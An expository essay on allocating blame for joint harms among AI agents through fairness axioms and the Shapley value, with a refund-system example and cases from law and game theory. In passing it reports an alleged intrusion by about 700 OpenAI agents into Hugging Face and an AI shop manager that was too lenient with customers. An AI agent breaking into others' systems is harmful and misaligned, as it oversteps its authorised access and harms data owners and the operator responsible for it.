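# Which fairness axioms a division of responsibility among AI agents can satisfy

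## Blame for a joint harm as a cost to be shared

Responsibility allocation is the problem of deciding how much of a joint harm to assign to each party that helped cause it. Lawyers and philosophers have long worked on this problem for people and firms. It also arises when several AI agents work on one job and the job goes wrong. AI agents are software systems that use AI models and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. One approach, which computer scientists took from the economics of cost sharing, is to quantify the harm that each group of agents could have avoided and then apply an allocation rule, a fixed method for turning those numbers into a share for each agent. Researchers choose among the many such rules by writing down fairness requirements, or axioms, and working out which rules meet which axioms.

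Suppose a company handles customer refunds with three agents. Agent A writes the refund orders, agent B checks them, and agent C pays them out, subject to a spending cap. One day A issues a faulty order, B misses the fault, and C releases the money without applying the cap. The company loses $120,000. It would have lost nothing if either A had written the order correctly or B had caught the fault. If C had applied the cap but A and B had still made their mistakes, the loss would have been $30,000.

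Splitting the loss of 120 equally charges each agent 40, even though C, unlike the others, could not have prevented all of it. Charging each agent the amount it could have prevented alone gives 120, 120 and 90, which add up to 330, almost three times the loss. Charging only A, which made the initial error, excuses a checker whose only job was to catch such errors.

Real systems already raise the question. The nearest documented parallel is small. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop where an AI manager's tasks included curbing an AI shopkeeper's generosity. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic gives no total for the lost revenue, but the shop's finances improved overall. The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for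 sharing AI models and datasets, was far more serious. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's attorney general alleged in a complaint that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days in July 2026, and that Hugging Face found the intrusion had reached five customer datasets.

### Cause, blame and liability

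California sued two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, rather than 700 agents. Who caused a harm, who deserves blame for it and who has to pay are separate questions, and a division of responsibility that is sensible for one can be wrong for another.

Causal responsibility concerns how an agent's conduct affected the outcome. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two autonomous cars that meet at a snowy junction, do not brake, and crash. When braking, one car fails to stop 20% of the time and the other 60%, so there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked. Mu and Najib's measure divides the remaining 0.88 between the cars. It assigns 0.64 to the car with the better chance of stopping and 0.24 to the other, because braking by the first car would have reduced the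 chance of a crash more. The calculation does not depend on what either car knew or intended, and Mu and Najib state that they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility.

Moral blame needs more than that. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) adopts an account from earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which blame depends on how far the agent believed it could change the outcome and what it believed it would have to give up to do so. Someone who could have prevented a harm only by giving up their life may be a cause of it, but we would not blame them. We would still blame a drunk driver who sincerely thought it was safe to drive, because we judge drivers by the beliefs they ought to have. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that this account captures at best one of the ways people use the word "blame". In the refund case, suppose the company had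 never given B the purchase records that would have exposed the fault. B's approval would still have released the money, but the blame would belong to whoever set B up that way.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that it makes no sense to blame an AI agent at all, because a model's outputs result from human decisions. They add that an investigation that starts with why the "rogue" agents behaved as they did risks building the company's defence for it. Someone who accepts all of this may still want to know each agent's share of the harm, just as an engineer will want to know how much of a flood came through a faulty valve without blaming the valve.

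Liability, the duty to pay, can be separate from both cause and blame. California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, along with restitution and the surrender of profits, and none of those sums requires a finding about which agent did what. Both sides argue about the company instead. The attorney general's case relies on foresight, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices, as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

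Charging an agent's owner for a harm works as long as the agent has an owner. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) makes this point about the same suit, in which California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would likewise make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems. Sometimes liability isn't divided at all. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. If three firms had supplied A, B and C, the refund company could collect the full 120 from any one of them and leave the three to argue about shares afterwards.

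An AI agent usually pays nothing itself, so its share has to serve another purpose. It may be a diagnosis: if most of the 120 is assigned to B, the company should fix its checking first. It may be a training signal, a penalty that the agents should be able to reduce by behaving better. Or it may be a bill to the developer or operator, which matters when different firms are responsible for different agents. (A single firm that owns all three bears the whole 120 however it is divided.) The use affects which flaws are tolerable. A diagnosis can leave part of the harm unassigned, but a bill that does so leaves the victim only partly compensated. A training signal that penalises improvement will train agents not to improve, while a one-off diagnosis might still be useful despite the same flaw. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla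 and Radanovic, 2021), whose definitions are used below, is concerned with evaluation. It scores each agent for its part in a team's shortfall, and distinguishes this from "credit assignment", the problem of working out each agent's contribution so that the agents can learn more easily.

### From dams and runways to blame

Judging each agent separately can miss blame that belongs to the group. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish this year. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he concludes that his own restraint would change nothing, and he overfishes. The fish die out. If we judge each fisherman only on what he believed he could change, he is almost blameless, although the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with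 groups. They ask how blameworthy each possible group of fishermen is, given how hard it would have been for that group to coordinate, and only then divide the blame among individuals.

Cost sharing follows the same order, but it grew out of more ordinary disputes about bills. The United States set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, and the Authority's dams served river navigation, flood control and electric power. The law required it to divide the cost among these purposes, and the part charged to power affected what counted as a fair price for electricity. One dam for all three purposes was cheaper than a separate dam for each, so no purpose had an obvious cost of its own. In a 1942 book on the Authority, the economist Joseph Ransmeier asked, among other things, that no purpose or combination of purposes pay more than a separate project for it would have cost. Game theorists generalized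 such requirements from the 1950s on, and airport landing fees became a standard example in the 1970s.

In the airport version, suppose that small planes need a short runway, which costs 60, and jets need a long one, which costs 100 and can also take small planes. One long runway therefore serves both for 100, while separate runways would cost 160. The owners of the planes must decide how to divide the saving of 60.

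The refund case has the same form as a cost-sharing problem if we replace the cost of serving a group with the harm that the group could have avoided. Every group has a number, there is a single total to divide, and the numbers overlap because A, B and C could each have stopped much of the same loss. The arithmetic is the same whether the 120 is the price of a runway or money that went to the wrong customer.

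The reasons behind the arithmetic change when it is used to divide blame. An airline that would pay less by building its own runway can leave the joint project, so a limit on what each group pays helps to hold the project together. No agent can withdraw from a harm that has already happened, so a similar limit on blame has to rest on fairness alone. The figures for blame are also less certain. A contractor can quote a price for a shorter runway, but "the loss if C had applied the cap" is an estimate of something that never occurred. These figures also depend on the agents' conduct, which may change once the agents, or the people who train them, know how blame will be divided.

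### The axioms

An axiom here is a requirement on allocation rules, and a reader may accept or reject it. Most of the axioms concern what an agent *adds* to a group, meaning how much more of the harm the group could have avoided with the agent than without it. C on its own adds 90, but it adds nothing to a group that already contains A, because A could have avoided the whole loss without help.

- *Full allocation*: the shares add up to exactly the harm. Otherwise part of the loss falls on nobody, or the agents together answer for more than happened.
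- *Symmetry*: two agents who add the same amount to every group get the same share. A name or a job title should not move the bill.
- *Null-agent axiom*: an agent who adds nothing to any group gets a share of zero. Bystanders should not pay.
- *Additivity*: if two separate harms go into one account, each agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares in the two. Nobody should gain or lose by the way an accountant bundles incidents.
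- *Contribution monotonicity*: an agent's share never falls when its contribution to every group stays the same or rises. Having had more power to prevent harm should not earn a discount.
- *Performance monotonicity*: with the others' conduct fixed, an agent never pays more for acting in a way that leaves the joint result equal or better. Without this, an agent can lower its share by doing worse.
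- *Coalitional monotonicity*: if the figure for one group rises and all others stay the same, no member of that group gets a smaller share. New evidence against a group is a poor reason to let one of its members off.
- *Group limit*: no group pays more than the harm it could have avoided. Anything above that is a charge for something outside the group's power.
- *Consistency*: when one agent pays its share and leaves, applying the same rule to the rest leaves their shares unchanged. An early settlement should not reopen everybody else's.

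The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. Full allocation is usually called "efficiency", a word with another meaning in economics. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the null-agent axiom "invariance" and the group limit "rationality". In game theory, the full allocations that respect the group limit form the core. Mu and Najib use "consistency" to mean that an agent's share does not fall when its influence grows, which is unrelated to the consistency axiom about agents who settle and leave.

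Performance monotonicity compares two ways an agent might have behaved, whereas the other axioms can be checked from the figures for the groups. Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced it as a new property and remark that work on cost sharing does not usually consider such properties. This is understandable, because the length of runway a jet needs does not depend on how hard its owner tries.

Even an axiom as mild-looking as symmetry can commit its user to a contentious judgment. In the refund case, A and B add the same amount to every group, so any rule that satisfies symmetry assigns equal blame to the agent that made the error and the agent that missed it. Someone who thinks making a mistake is worse than failing to catch one must either build that opinion into the figures or give up symmetry.

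Most of the axioms are also easy to satisfy if one gives up full allocation. A rule that assigns every agent zero blame meets all the other requirements on Triantafyllou and colleagues' basic list, but, as they point out, it provides no information about who contributed what.

### What the theorems establish

A characterisation theorem states that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, meets a given list of axioms. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate the well-known result that the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join, is the only rule that satisfies full allocation, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Anyone who objects to the shares it produces therefore has to say which of these axioms they would drop. The theorem doesn't justify the axioms themselves, and a different list may lead to a different rule.

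An impossibility theorem states that no rule can satisfy every axiom on a given list. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives a recent one for groups that mix humans and AI agents. Its axioms require that responsibility go only to those who causally contributed, that nobody's responsibility exceed what they could foresee, that at least one agent bear more than a negligible amount for every type of outcome, and that the shares add up to the whole. Where nobody could foresee much, the limits set by foresight could plausibly add up to less than the whole. The axioms are deliberately weak, which leaves much less room to resolve a conflict by relaxing them than there would be with very demanding axioms.

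Axioms of this kind cover every possible case, so the refund case can prove that a rule violates an axiom but not that it satisfies one. Even if an impossibility theorem shows that no rule can satisfy all the axioms in every case, some division of a particular loss may still meet every axiom on the list that applies to it. A company whose accidents are all similar might never encounter the cases where the axioms conflict.

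## Measuring the harm each group of agents could have avoided

An allocation rule needs a number for every group of agents. This number is the group's *avoidable harm*, v(S), which is how much smaller the harm would have been if the members of group S had behaved well and all other agents had acted exactly as they did. The three agents in the refund case form seven groups, so the rule needs seven of these figures, and with ten agents it would need 1,023.

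All amounts below are in thousands of dollars. Either A or B alone could have prevented the whole loss, so v(A) = v(B) = 120. C alone could have limited the loss to 30, so v(C) = 90. Every larger group contains A or B, so it could have avoided the full 120.

*Caused harm*, c(S), is the harm done in the opposite experiment, where the members of S act badly and everyone else acts well. A's faulty order alone does no damage, because B catches it. If A and B both act badly and C applies the cap, the damage is 30. The damage reaches 120 only if all three act badly.

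| Group | Avoidable harm, v | Caused harm, c |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 |
| B | 120 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 0 |
| A and B | 120 | 30 |
| A and C | 120 | 0 |
| B and C | 120 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 120 | 120 |

### Two tables for one event

Either column can be calculated from the other. If only A and B act badly, then only C acts well, and the company loses 30. For this case, the left column lists the 90 that C's good conduct would have saved, and the right column lists the 30 that A and B would still have lost. In general, c(S) equals v(all) minus v(all except S), so c(AB) = 120 − 90 = 30.

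Of the $120, $30 was lost because A and B both failed, and the other $90 because all three agents failed. A group's caused harm is the part of the loss for which every necessary failure lies inside the group, and its avoidable harm is the part for which at least one does. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026), which concerns losses that spread from one party to the next, uses a table of caused harm. Each group's figure in that table is the share of the spreading paths that run only through its members, not counting the party where a path ends.

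Lawyers can use both columns to limit what a group pays. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, study injuries that successive wrongdoers make worse, and the refund case fits their model with immediate damages of 0, 30 and 90. They treat caused harm, which they call "potential damage", as the least a group should pay, and avoidable harm, which they call "additional damage", as the most it should pay. When the shares have to add up to the total, the two limits are equivalent. For example, requiring A and B to pay at least 30 between them is the same as requiring C to pay at most 90.

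Some rules nevertheless give different answers on the two columns. The but-for rule assigns each agent its own entry in the v column, but the same method applied to the c column assigns every agent zero. The Shapley value gives the same answer on both because it averages each agent's contribution over all orders of adding the agents. In the v column, adding C, then A, then B gives contributions of 90, 30 and 0. In the c column, the reverse order gives each agent the same contribution as before, with 0 for B, 30 for A and 90 for C. Every order in one column matches the reverse order in the other in this way, so the averages agree.

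The two columns stop giving the same shares if the agents have unequal weights, which Ferey and Dehez allow a judge to assign when one wrongdoer's conduct was worse. Suppose A's error deserves double weight. In the c column, A takes two thirds of the 30 that needed A and B and half of the 90 that needed all three, which makes 65. The v column also splits into pieces, but some are negative, because A and B each count the same 120 and the overlap has to be subtracted. Double weight gives A a larger part of those corrections too, which brings its share to 25. With equal weights, A's share would be 45 in either column, so a weight meant to increase A's share lowers it by 20 when the v column is used.

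### When neither agent could have prevented the harm alone

In the refund case the single-agent figures add up to far more than the loss, but they can also add up to zero. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. Two campers, Rosaria and Vincenzo, each fail to put out a campfire. The fires escape, join and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone.

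If the harm is 100, then v(1) = v(2) = 0, because neither camper could have saved the lodge alone, and v(12) = 100. Caused harm, the c column, is 100 for each camper and 100 for the pair. Two AI agents that independently post the same password in public would produce the same table. The money-following method fails here because no single failure was necessary for any of the damage. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) sets out the general version, in which any group table is a sum of pieces that each require certain members, and the pieces may be negative. For the fires, the pieces of the c column are 100 for the first camper, 100 for the second and −100 for the pair.

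Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, would reject the figure of zero for one camper. They consider someone who throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person has already thrown one, and argue that the thrower is fully responsible even if the throw might have changed nothing. In their view, expectations about what other people will do are no excuse, so they compare the chances of harm under the strategies open to an agent across all the scenarios it might face. Avoidable harm is instead calculated with the others' actual conduct held fixed. Heitzig and Hiller's approach seems better suited to moral judgment than to dividing a bill, because two throwers can each be fully responsible for a single broken window. They accept that their measures may sometimes assign what looks like too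 much responsibility.

You can fill in a table of the harm each group could have avoided without first deciding who caused what. Ferey and Dehez imagine adding a man named Smith, who was speeding on a distant highway, to a case about three people who pushed a car off a mountain. No group would have avoided more harm if Smith had driven carefully, so he adds zero to every group's entry, and under the null-agent axiom he owes no share of the damages.

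### Constructions for AI agents

The coarsest table has only ones and zeros. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), Baier, Funke and Majumdar give a group 1 if it contains a coalition that is responsible for an event and 0 otherwise. If "responsible" means "could have prevented it" and the event is "the company lost money", A and B score 1 and C scores 0. C then adds nothing to any group's score and drops out of the division. If the event is "the company lost more than $50,000", C scores 1 like the others. The scores in a yes-or-no table therefore depend heavily on how the investigator words the event.

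Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the amounts, and they allow for agents that act many times. In their model, a multi-agent Markov decision process, the system is always in some state. All the agents choose an action at the same moment, and their combined choice yields a joint reward and sets the odds of the next state. Later rewards count for slightly less. An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the score of the team, J, is the total reward it can expect. The *marginal inefficiency* of a group is then

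Δ(S) = J(best policies for S, the others unchanged) − J(everyone's actual policies).

The harm that all the agents together could have avoided is the gap between the team's performance and the best possible performance. Adding an agent to a group never reduces the harm the group could have avoided, because the added agent could always keep its old policy.

One of their simulations shows how much the figures can vary while the agents' conduct stays the same. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, move through a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each scoring step, the team gains a point if the weights of the agents choosing the lower level add up to at least a set threshold, and loses one otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. When the threshold is 1, any agent could have avoided the whole shortfall alone. At 7, no single agent could have, and only the third and fourth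 could as a pair. No group without the fourth agent has any avoidable shortfall, because the other three weights add up to only 6. At 10, avoiding the shortfall takes all four agents.

Because J is an expected score, marginal inefficiency measures average behavior rather than what happened in a single incident. If B misses one faulty order in fifty, its figure reflects that rate across all the orders it is likely to see, whether or not a particular faulty order got through. This is useful to an engineer deciding which agent to retrain. But a company that wants to divide yesterday's loss of 120 needs figures for yesterday, which an investigator would have to reconstruct from logs.

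Friedenberg and Halpern add something that both of these constructions leave out, a discount for the cost of acting together. For any plan the group could have carried out, its *group blameworthiness* is

(fall in the probability of the harm) × (N − extra cost of the plan) / N,

where N is a number that sets how heavily costs count, and a plan that costs no more than what the group actually did gets no discount. The group's figure is the highest value that any feasible plan achieves.

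In the lake example from the previous section, the fish die out if ten or more of the hundred fishermen overfish. Suppose that all hundred certainly will. At least 91 must hold back to save the fish. A group of 90 can't save them, because the other ten would still overfish, so its figure is 0. Friedenberg and Halpern give no costs for this case, so suppose that organizing and the lost catch cost 1 unit for each fisherman who holds back, and that N is 250. A group of 91 could lower the probability of collapse from 1 to 0, so its figure is 1 × (250 − 91)/250, or about 0.64. The figure for all hundred is the same, because only 91 of them need to hold back. If restraint cost twice as much, the figure would be about 0.27. If no two fishermen shared a language, organizing would cost so much that the figure would be close to 0 for every group.

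A small group can also prevent harm by changing what others do. Friedenberg and Halpern note that some of the fishermen might be powerful enough to impose fines. Suppose twenty of them could do so at a cost of 50, and the fines would cut the chance of collapse to 0.4. The group's figure is then 0.6 × 200/250 = 0.48, even though fishing less themselves would not have lowered the chance of collapse.

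Even the full group's figure of 0.64 is less than 1. Friedenberg and Halpern's version of full allocation divides only the blame assigned to the whole group, so no agent receives the part excused by the cost of coordination.

The result also depends on whose beliefs supply the probabilities in the formula. In another of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that all its members thought should pass. One member who voted no believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. Given her beliefs, pressure from the whole committee would have raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.453, and the committee's figure after the discount for cost is 0.390. Another member who voted no put the chance at 40%, which raises the gain to 0.651 and the figure to 0.560, even though the vote and the options were the same. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whether to use an agent's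 own beliefs or those that society thinks it should have held.

### What counts as acting well

The phrase "if the agents had acted well" might mean that they took the best action available, took the care that the job reasonably required, or did not act at all. The refund figures assume the second meaning, due care, so A writes correctly, B checks properly, and C applies the cap.

Suppose C could also have held any unusually large order for a person to review, although nobody had told it to. Under a best-possible standard, C alone could then have avoided the whole loss. Suppose also that orders go through unless somebody rejects them. If we instead compare each agent with one that does nothing, A and C could each have avoided the whole loss, and B could have avoided none of it.

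| Standard | v(A) | v(B) | v(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due care | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| Best possible | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Not acting at all | 120 | 0 | 120 |

In the second row the agents are interchangeable, so symmetry and full allocation require a charge of 40 each. In the third, B adds nothing to any group, so the null-agent axiom requires a charge of zero, even though B was a checker that failed to check. The axioms and the facts of the day are the same in both rows. Inaction is a poor standard for an agent whose whole job is to stop other agents' mistakes, because inaction is the failure at issue. It makes more sense for an intruder who should not have been there. Heitzig and Hiller likewise let whoever builds the model decide which actions an agent had, including the various ways of doing nothing.

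The best-possible standard can also give odd results. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who adopt it, describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. The second ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by driving differently. The first obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the crash by breaking the speed limit. Judged by the best outcome available, the first driver deserves more blame. A due-care standard blames neither driver, because the first drove lawfully and the second would still have crashed after stopping at the sign. A breach of the rules that made no difference to the harm does not appear in a table of avoidable harm, so penalising it requires a separate measure. Triantafyllou and colleagues regard judging conduct by rules as a complement to their approach.

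A fixed standard such as due care can also make a larger group look less able to prevent harm than a smaller one. In an example from Ferey and Dehez, A and B push a car with forces of 5 and 20 while C pulls against them with 15, and a net force of 10 or more in either direction destroys the car. If only A had stopped, the net force would have been 5 and the car would have survived. If A and B had both stopped, as due care requires, C's force of 15 would have destroyed it. So A alone could have avoided all the harm, while A and B together could have avoided none. This cannot happen with marginal inefficiency, because the pair could choose to have only A stop.

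Letting each group choose its best response also means that v and c are no longer related by a simple subtraction. C's best action when A and B are making mistakes may differ from what it should do when they are behaving well, so "only A and B act badly" and "only C acts well" may describe different situations. An investigator who wants both tables therefore has to work out each one separately.

### Substitutes and complements

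Agents are *substitutes* in avoiding harm if an agent never adds more avoided harm to a larger group than to a smaller group inside it. For example, A adds 120 on its own, 30 if C is already acting well, and 0 if B is. Each careful agent leaves less harm for the others to prevent, and companies hope for this when they install several independent checks.

Agents are *complements* if the amount an agent adds to the harm a group could have avoided never shrinks as the group grows. One careful camper could not have saved any of the lodge, but two could have saved all of it. The fishermen who can only hold back behave in much the same way up to the 91st. The group's figure is 0 with 90 of them and rises to 0.64 when the 91st joins.

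For caused harm, the labels swap. A adds nothing to the c column alone, 30 when B is also failing, and 120 when B and C both are. So A, B and C are complements in causing harm and substitutes in preventing it, while the two campers are the reverse. The literature usually calls a table of complements "convex". *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) describes the tables for successive injuries as convex, and the table of spreading paths in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* is also convex. Both papers' tables contain caused harm. A reader who mistook it for avoidable harm would conclude that nobody could have helped much alone, when any single link in the chain could have stopped everything that passed through it.

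Many cases combine complements and substitutes. In another example from Ferey and Dehez, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, and anything above 75 kills the fish. The first firm could have saved the fish by itself by not polluting. Neither of the other two could have done so alone, but together they could have. Those two are complements to each other and, as a pair, a substitute for the first.

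## The axioms that single out the Shapley value

The Shapley value can divide a harm whether the agents are substitutes, complements or a mixture of the two. The calculation starts with every agent behaving badly and then corrects them one at a time. An agent's share is the amount of harm its own correction removes, averaged over all possible orders of correction. These orders are unrelated to the order in which the agents acted.

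The three agents in the refund case can be corrected in six orders. The table lists how much of the loss each correction removes, in thousands of dollars.

| Order of correction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Average | 45 | 45 | 30 |

When A or B comes first, correcting it removes the whole loss and leaves nothing for the others. When C comes first, correcting it removes 90, and correcting the next agent removes the remaining 30. Every row adds up to 120, so the averages do too.

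Ten agents can come in more than three million orders, so the usual formula sorts the orders by which agents come before agent i:

share of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In this formula, n is the number of agents, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and s is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three agents, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single agent and 1/3 for the pair. A adds 120 to the empty group, 0 to B, 30 to C, and 0 to B and C together, so its share is 40 + 0 + 5 + 0 = 45.

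A quicker way to calculate the shares from the figures for caused harm is to split each part of the loss equally among the agents whose failures were necessary for it. A and B each take 15 of the 30 that required both their failures, and all three agents take 30 each of the other 90, so the shares are again 45, 45 and 30. C's share is smaller because the 30 would have been lost even if C had applied the cap.

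### Shapley's four axioms

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies full allocation, symmetry, the null-agent axiom and additivity. His original list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, had three axioms because one combined full allocation with the null-agent axiom. It required that if a group includes every agent who adds anything, its members' shares add up to the value assigned to that group.

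The proof works much like the shortcut. We treat the two parts of the refund loss, 30 and 90, as separate harms. Either A or B could have prevented the 30, and C adds nothing to any group's figure for it, so the null-agent axiom sets C's share at zero. Symmetry and full allocation then give A and B 15 each. Any of the three could have prevented the 90, so symmetry and full allocation give them 30 each. Additivity requires each agent's share of the whole loss to be the sum of its shares of the two parts, so the axioms determine every share. Every other table also breaks up into parts like these. Some parts may be negative, but we can move those to the other side of the equation and work with positive ones.

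The lecture notes *The Shapley value* add that the axioms are independent, so if any one is dropped, other rules satisfy the rest. Here is one such rule for each axiom.

| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other three | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Full allocation | Charge each agent what it alone could have avoided | 120, 120, 90 |
| Symmetry | Always correct the agents in the order A, B, C | 120, 0, 0 |
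| Null agent | Divide every harm equally among all the agents | 40, 40, 40 |
| Additivity | Divide every harm equally among the agents that add something | 40, 40, 40 |

The last two rules agree here only because the refund case has no bystanders. If a fourth agent had only kept a log of the orders, equal division would charge it 30, while the rule in the last row would charge it nothing.

That last rule also shows what additivity is for. C's owner pays 40 if the company holds one inquiry into the whole loss, but only 30 if it holds separate inquiries into the 30 and the 90, because C owes nothing for the 30. C's owner would therefore ask for two inquiries, and the owners of A and B would ask for one, since each would pay 40 instead of 45. Under an additive rule, each owner would pay the same either way.

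Additivity is harder to defend when one incident affects how we judge another. Suppose B misses a faulty order on Monday, receives a warning, and misses another on Friday. Many people would say the second failure is worse because of the first. An additive rule just adds B's shares of responsibility for the two incidents, so anyone who wants to hold B more responsible for ignoring the warning must build that into Friday's figures or make an adjustment outside the rule.

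### Young's three axioms

*Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) proves that only the Shapley value satisfies full allocation, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. The proof does not assume additivity or the null-agent axiom. Young thought this result supported using the value where the underlying facts change, as in cost allocation.

Contribution monotonicity excludes some rules that seem reasonable, such as dividing the loss in proportion to what each agent could have avoided alone. In the refund case, A, B and C could have avoided 120, 120 and 90, so their shares are about 43.6, 43.6 and 32.7. If the company had instead lost only 90, and any of the three agents could have prevented all of it, each would pay 30. C's contributions are the same in both cases, since it adds 90 on its own and nothing to any group that contains another agent. Yet C pays 2.7 more in the refund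 case, because A and B failed to prevent a further 30 that C could not have prevented.

Young's theorem needs only part of this axiom. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains that it is enough for an agent's share to depend only on its own contributions.

*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) proves the theorem by relating each case to simpler ones, and the refund case needs only one simpler case. In that simpler case the agents are interchangeable, so any rule that satisfies Young's three axioms must give each of them 30, by symmetry and full allocation. C's contributions are the same in the refund case, so C must pay 30 there too. That leaves 90 for A and B, who are interchangeable and so pay 45 each. Any such rule therefore agrees with the Shapley value in both cases.

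A case where no two agents are alike needs more links. Suppose 20 of the 120 was a bank fee that the company owed as soon as A issued the order. B could then have prevented only 100 of the loss, while C could still have prevented 90.

1. C's contributions are the same as before, so C pays 30.
2. To find B's share, remove the fee. The loss is now 100, A and B are interchangeable, and C still pays 30, so A and B pay 35 each.
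3. B's contributions are the same with or without the fee: 100 alone, 10 when added to C, and nothing when added to a group that contains A. So B also pays 35 when there is a fee.
4. A pays the remaining 55.

Pintér shows that such a chain always exists. At each step, we hold one agent's contributions fixed and change the rest of the table until that agent is interchangeable with those already matched. Eventually all the agents are interchangeable, and the axioms then determine their shares.

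Most of the cases in a chain never happened, so Young's theorem applies only to a rule that must cover them too. A company that wanted a rule for this one loss alone could choose any shares for A, B and C without contradicting the theorem. For teams of AI agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the imagined cases are at least possible. For any table that starts from zero and in which adding an agent never lowers a group's figure, they construct a one-step system that produces it. In that system, all the agents choose action 0 and earn nothing, but the team would have earned v(S) if the members of S had chosen action 1. Pintér proves that Young's theorem still holds when a rule has to cover only tables of this kind, and also when it has to cover only substitutes or only complements.

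Shapley's own list is less robust in this respect. Pintér notes that the list no longer singles out one rule if we consider only tables in which every agent adds something to every group. The null-agent axiom then never applies, and equal division satisfies the other three axioms.

Young's theorem also provides a quick test for any further axiom. Only the Shapley value satisfies Young's three axioms, so if it violates another axiom, no rule can satisfy all four. Performance monotonicity fails this test. Coalitional monotonicity passes, because raising one group's figure never lowers its members' contributions. The null-agent axiom also passes, because an agent who adds nothing has the same contributions as in a case with no avoidable harm, where symmetry and full allocation give everyone zero. Additivity passes too, so anyone who rejects it must also reject one of Young's three axioms.

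### The axioms as standards for blame

A theorem about sharing costs applies to blame only if its axioms make sense for blame. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that Young's three axioms do.

The committee that wrongly rejected a bill illustrates what contribution monotonicity takes into account. The member who gave each colleague a 60% chance of voting yes has a personal blameworthiness of 0.073, out of 0.390 for the committee. Suppose that switching her own vote would have cost her 500 units instead of 2,000. The committee's blameworthiness would stay the same, because its best plan was for everyone to apply social pressure while she kept her vote. Hers would rise to 0.120, because in some smaller groups the best plan would be for her to switch. The Shapley value reflects this difference because it averages over all groups.

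Suppose instead that she thought social pressure was less effective. The committee's figure falls to 0.317, because it could have done less to change the outcome, but hers rises slightly, to 0.079. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that her action may matter more when the group has no good alternative. This seems reasonable if we are judging one person, though it would be awkward to explain to someone whose figure rose while the group's fell.

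Symmetry is more open to objection, because it gives A and B equal responsibility even if A ignored an explicit warning that its order was faulty and B was just careless. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the law may also consider how far someone departed from a legal norm, but leave this for future work.

### Unequal weights

The usual reply to this objection is to use a weighted Shapley value, which divides each part of the caused harm in proportion to the agents' weights instead of equally. The table gives the shares when a judge doubles A's weight.

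| | Part that needed A and B | Part that needed all three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weight 2 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| B, weight 1 | 10 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| C, weight 1 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

*Allocation of fixed costs and the weighted Shapley value* traces this idea to Shapley and characterises it by how it treats an extra fixed cost. Only the agents concerned pay it, in proportion to their weights. If the failures of A and B had also forced the company to spend 12 on an audit, A would pay 8, B would pay 4, and C would pay nothing.

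Weights have to be used with the method that suits what is being divided. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, examined the axioms without symmetric treatment of agents and found two families of rules, one suited to sharing revenue and the other to allocating costs. The families have essentially only the ordinary Shapley value in common. Doubling A's weight lowered its share in the previous section because we applied the revenue method to avoidable harm, which gives shares of 25, 57.5 and 37.5. The cost method gives 65, 32.5 and 22.5 on the same figures.

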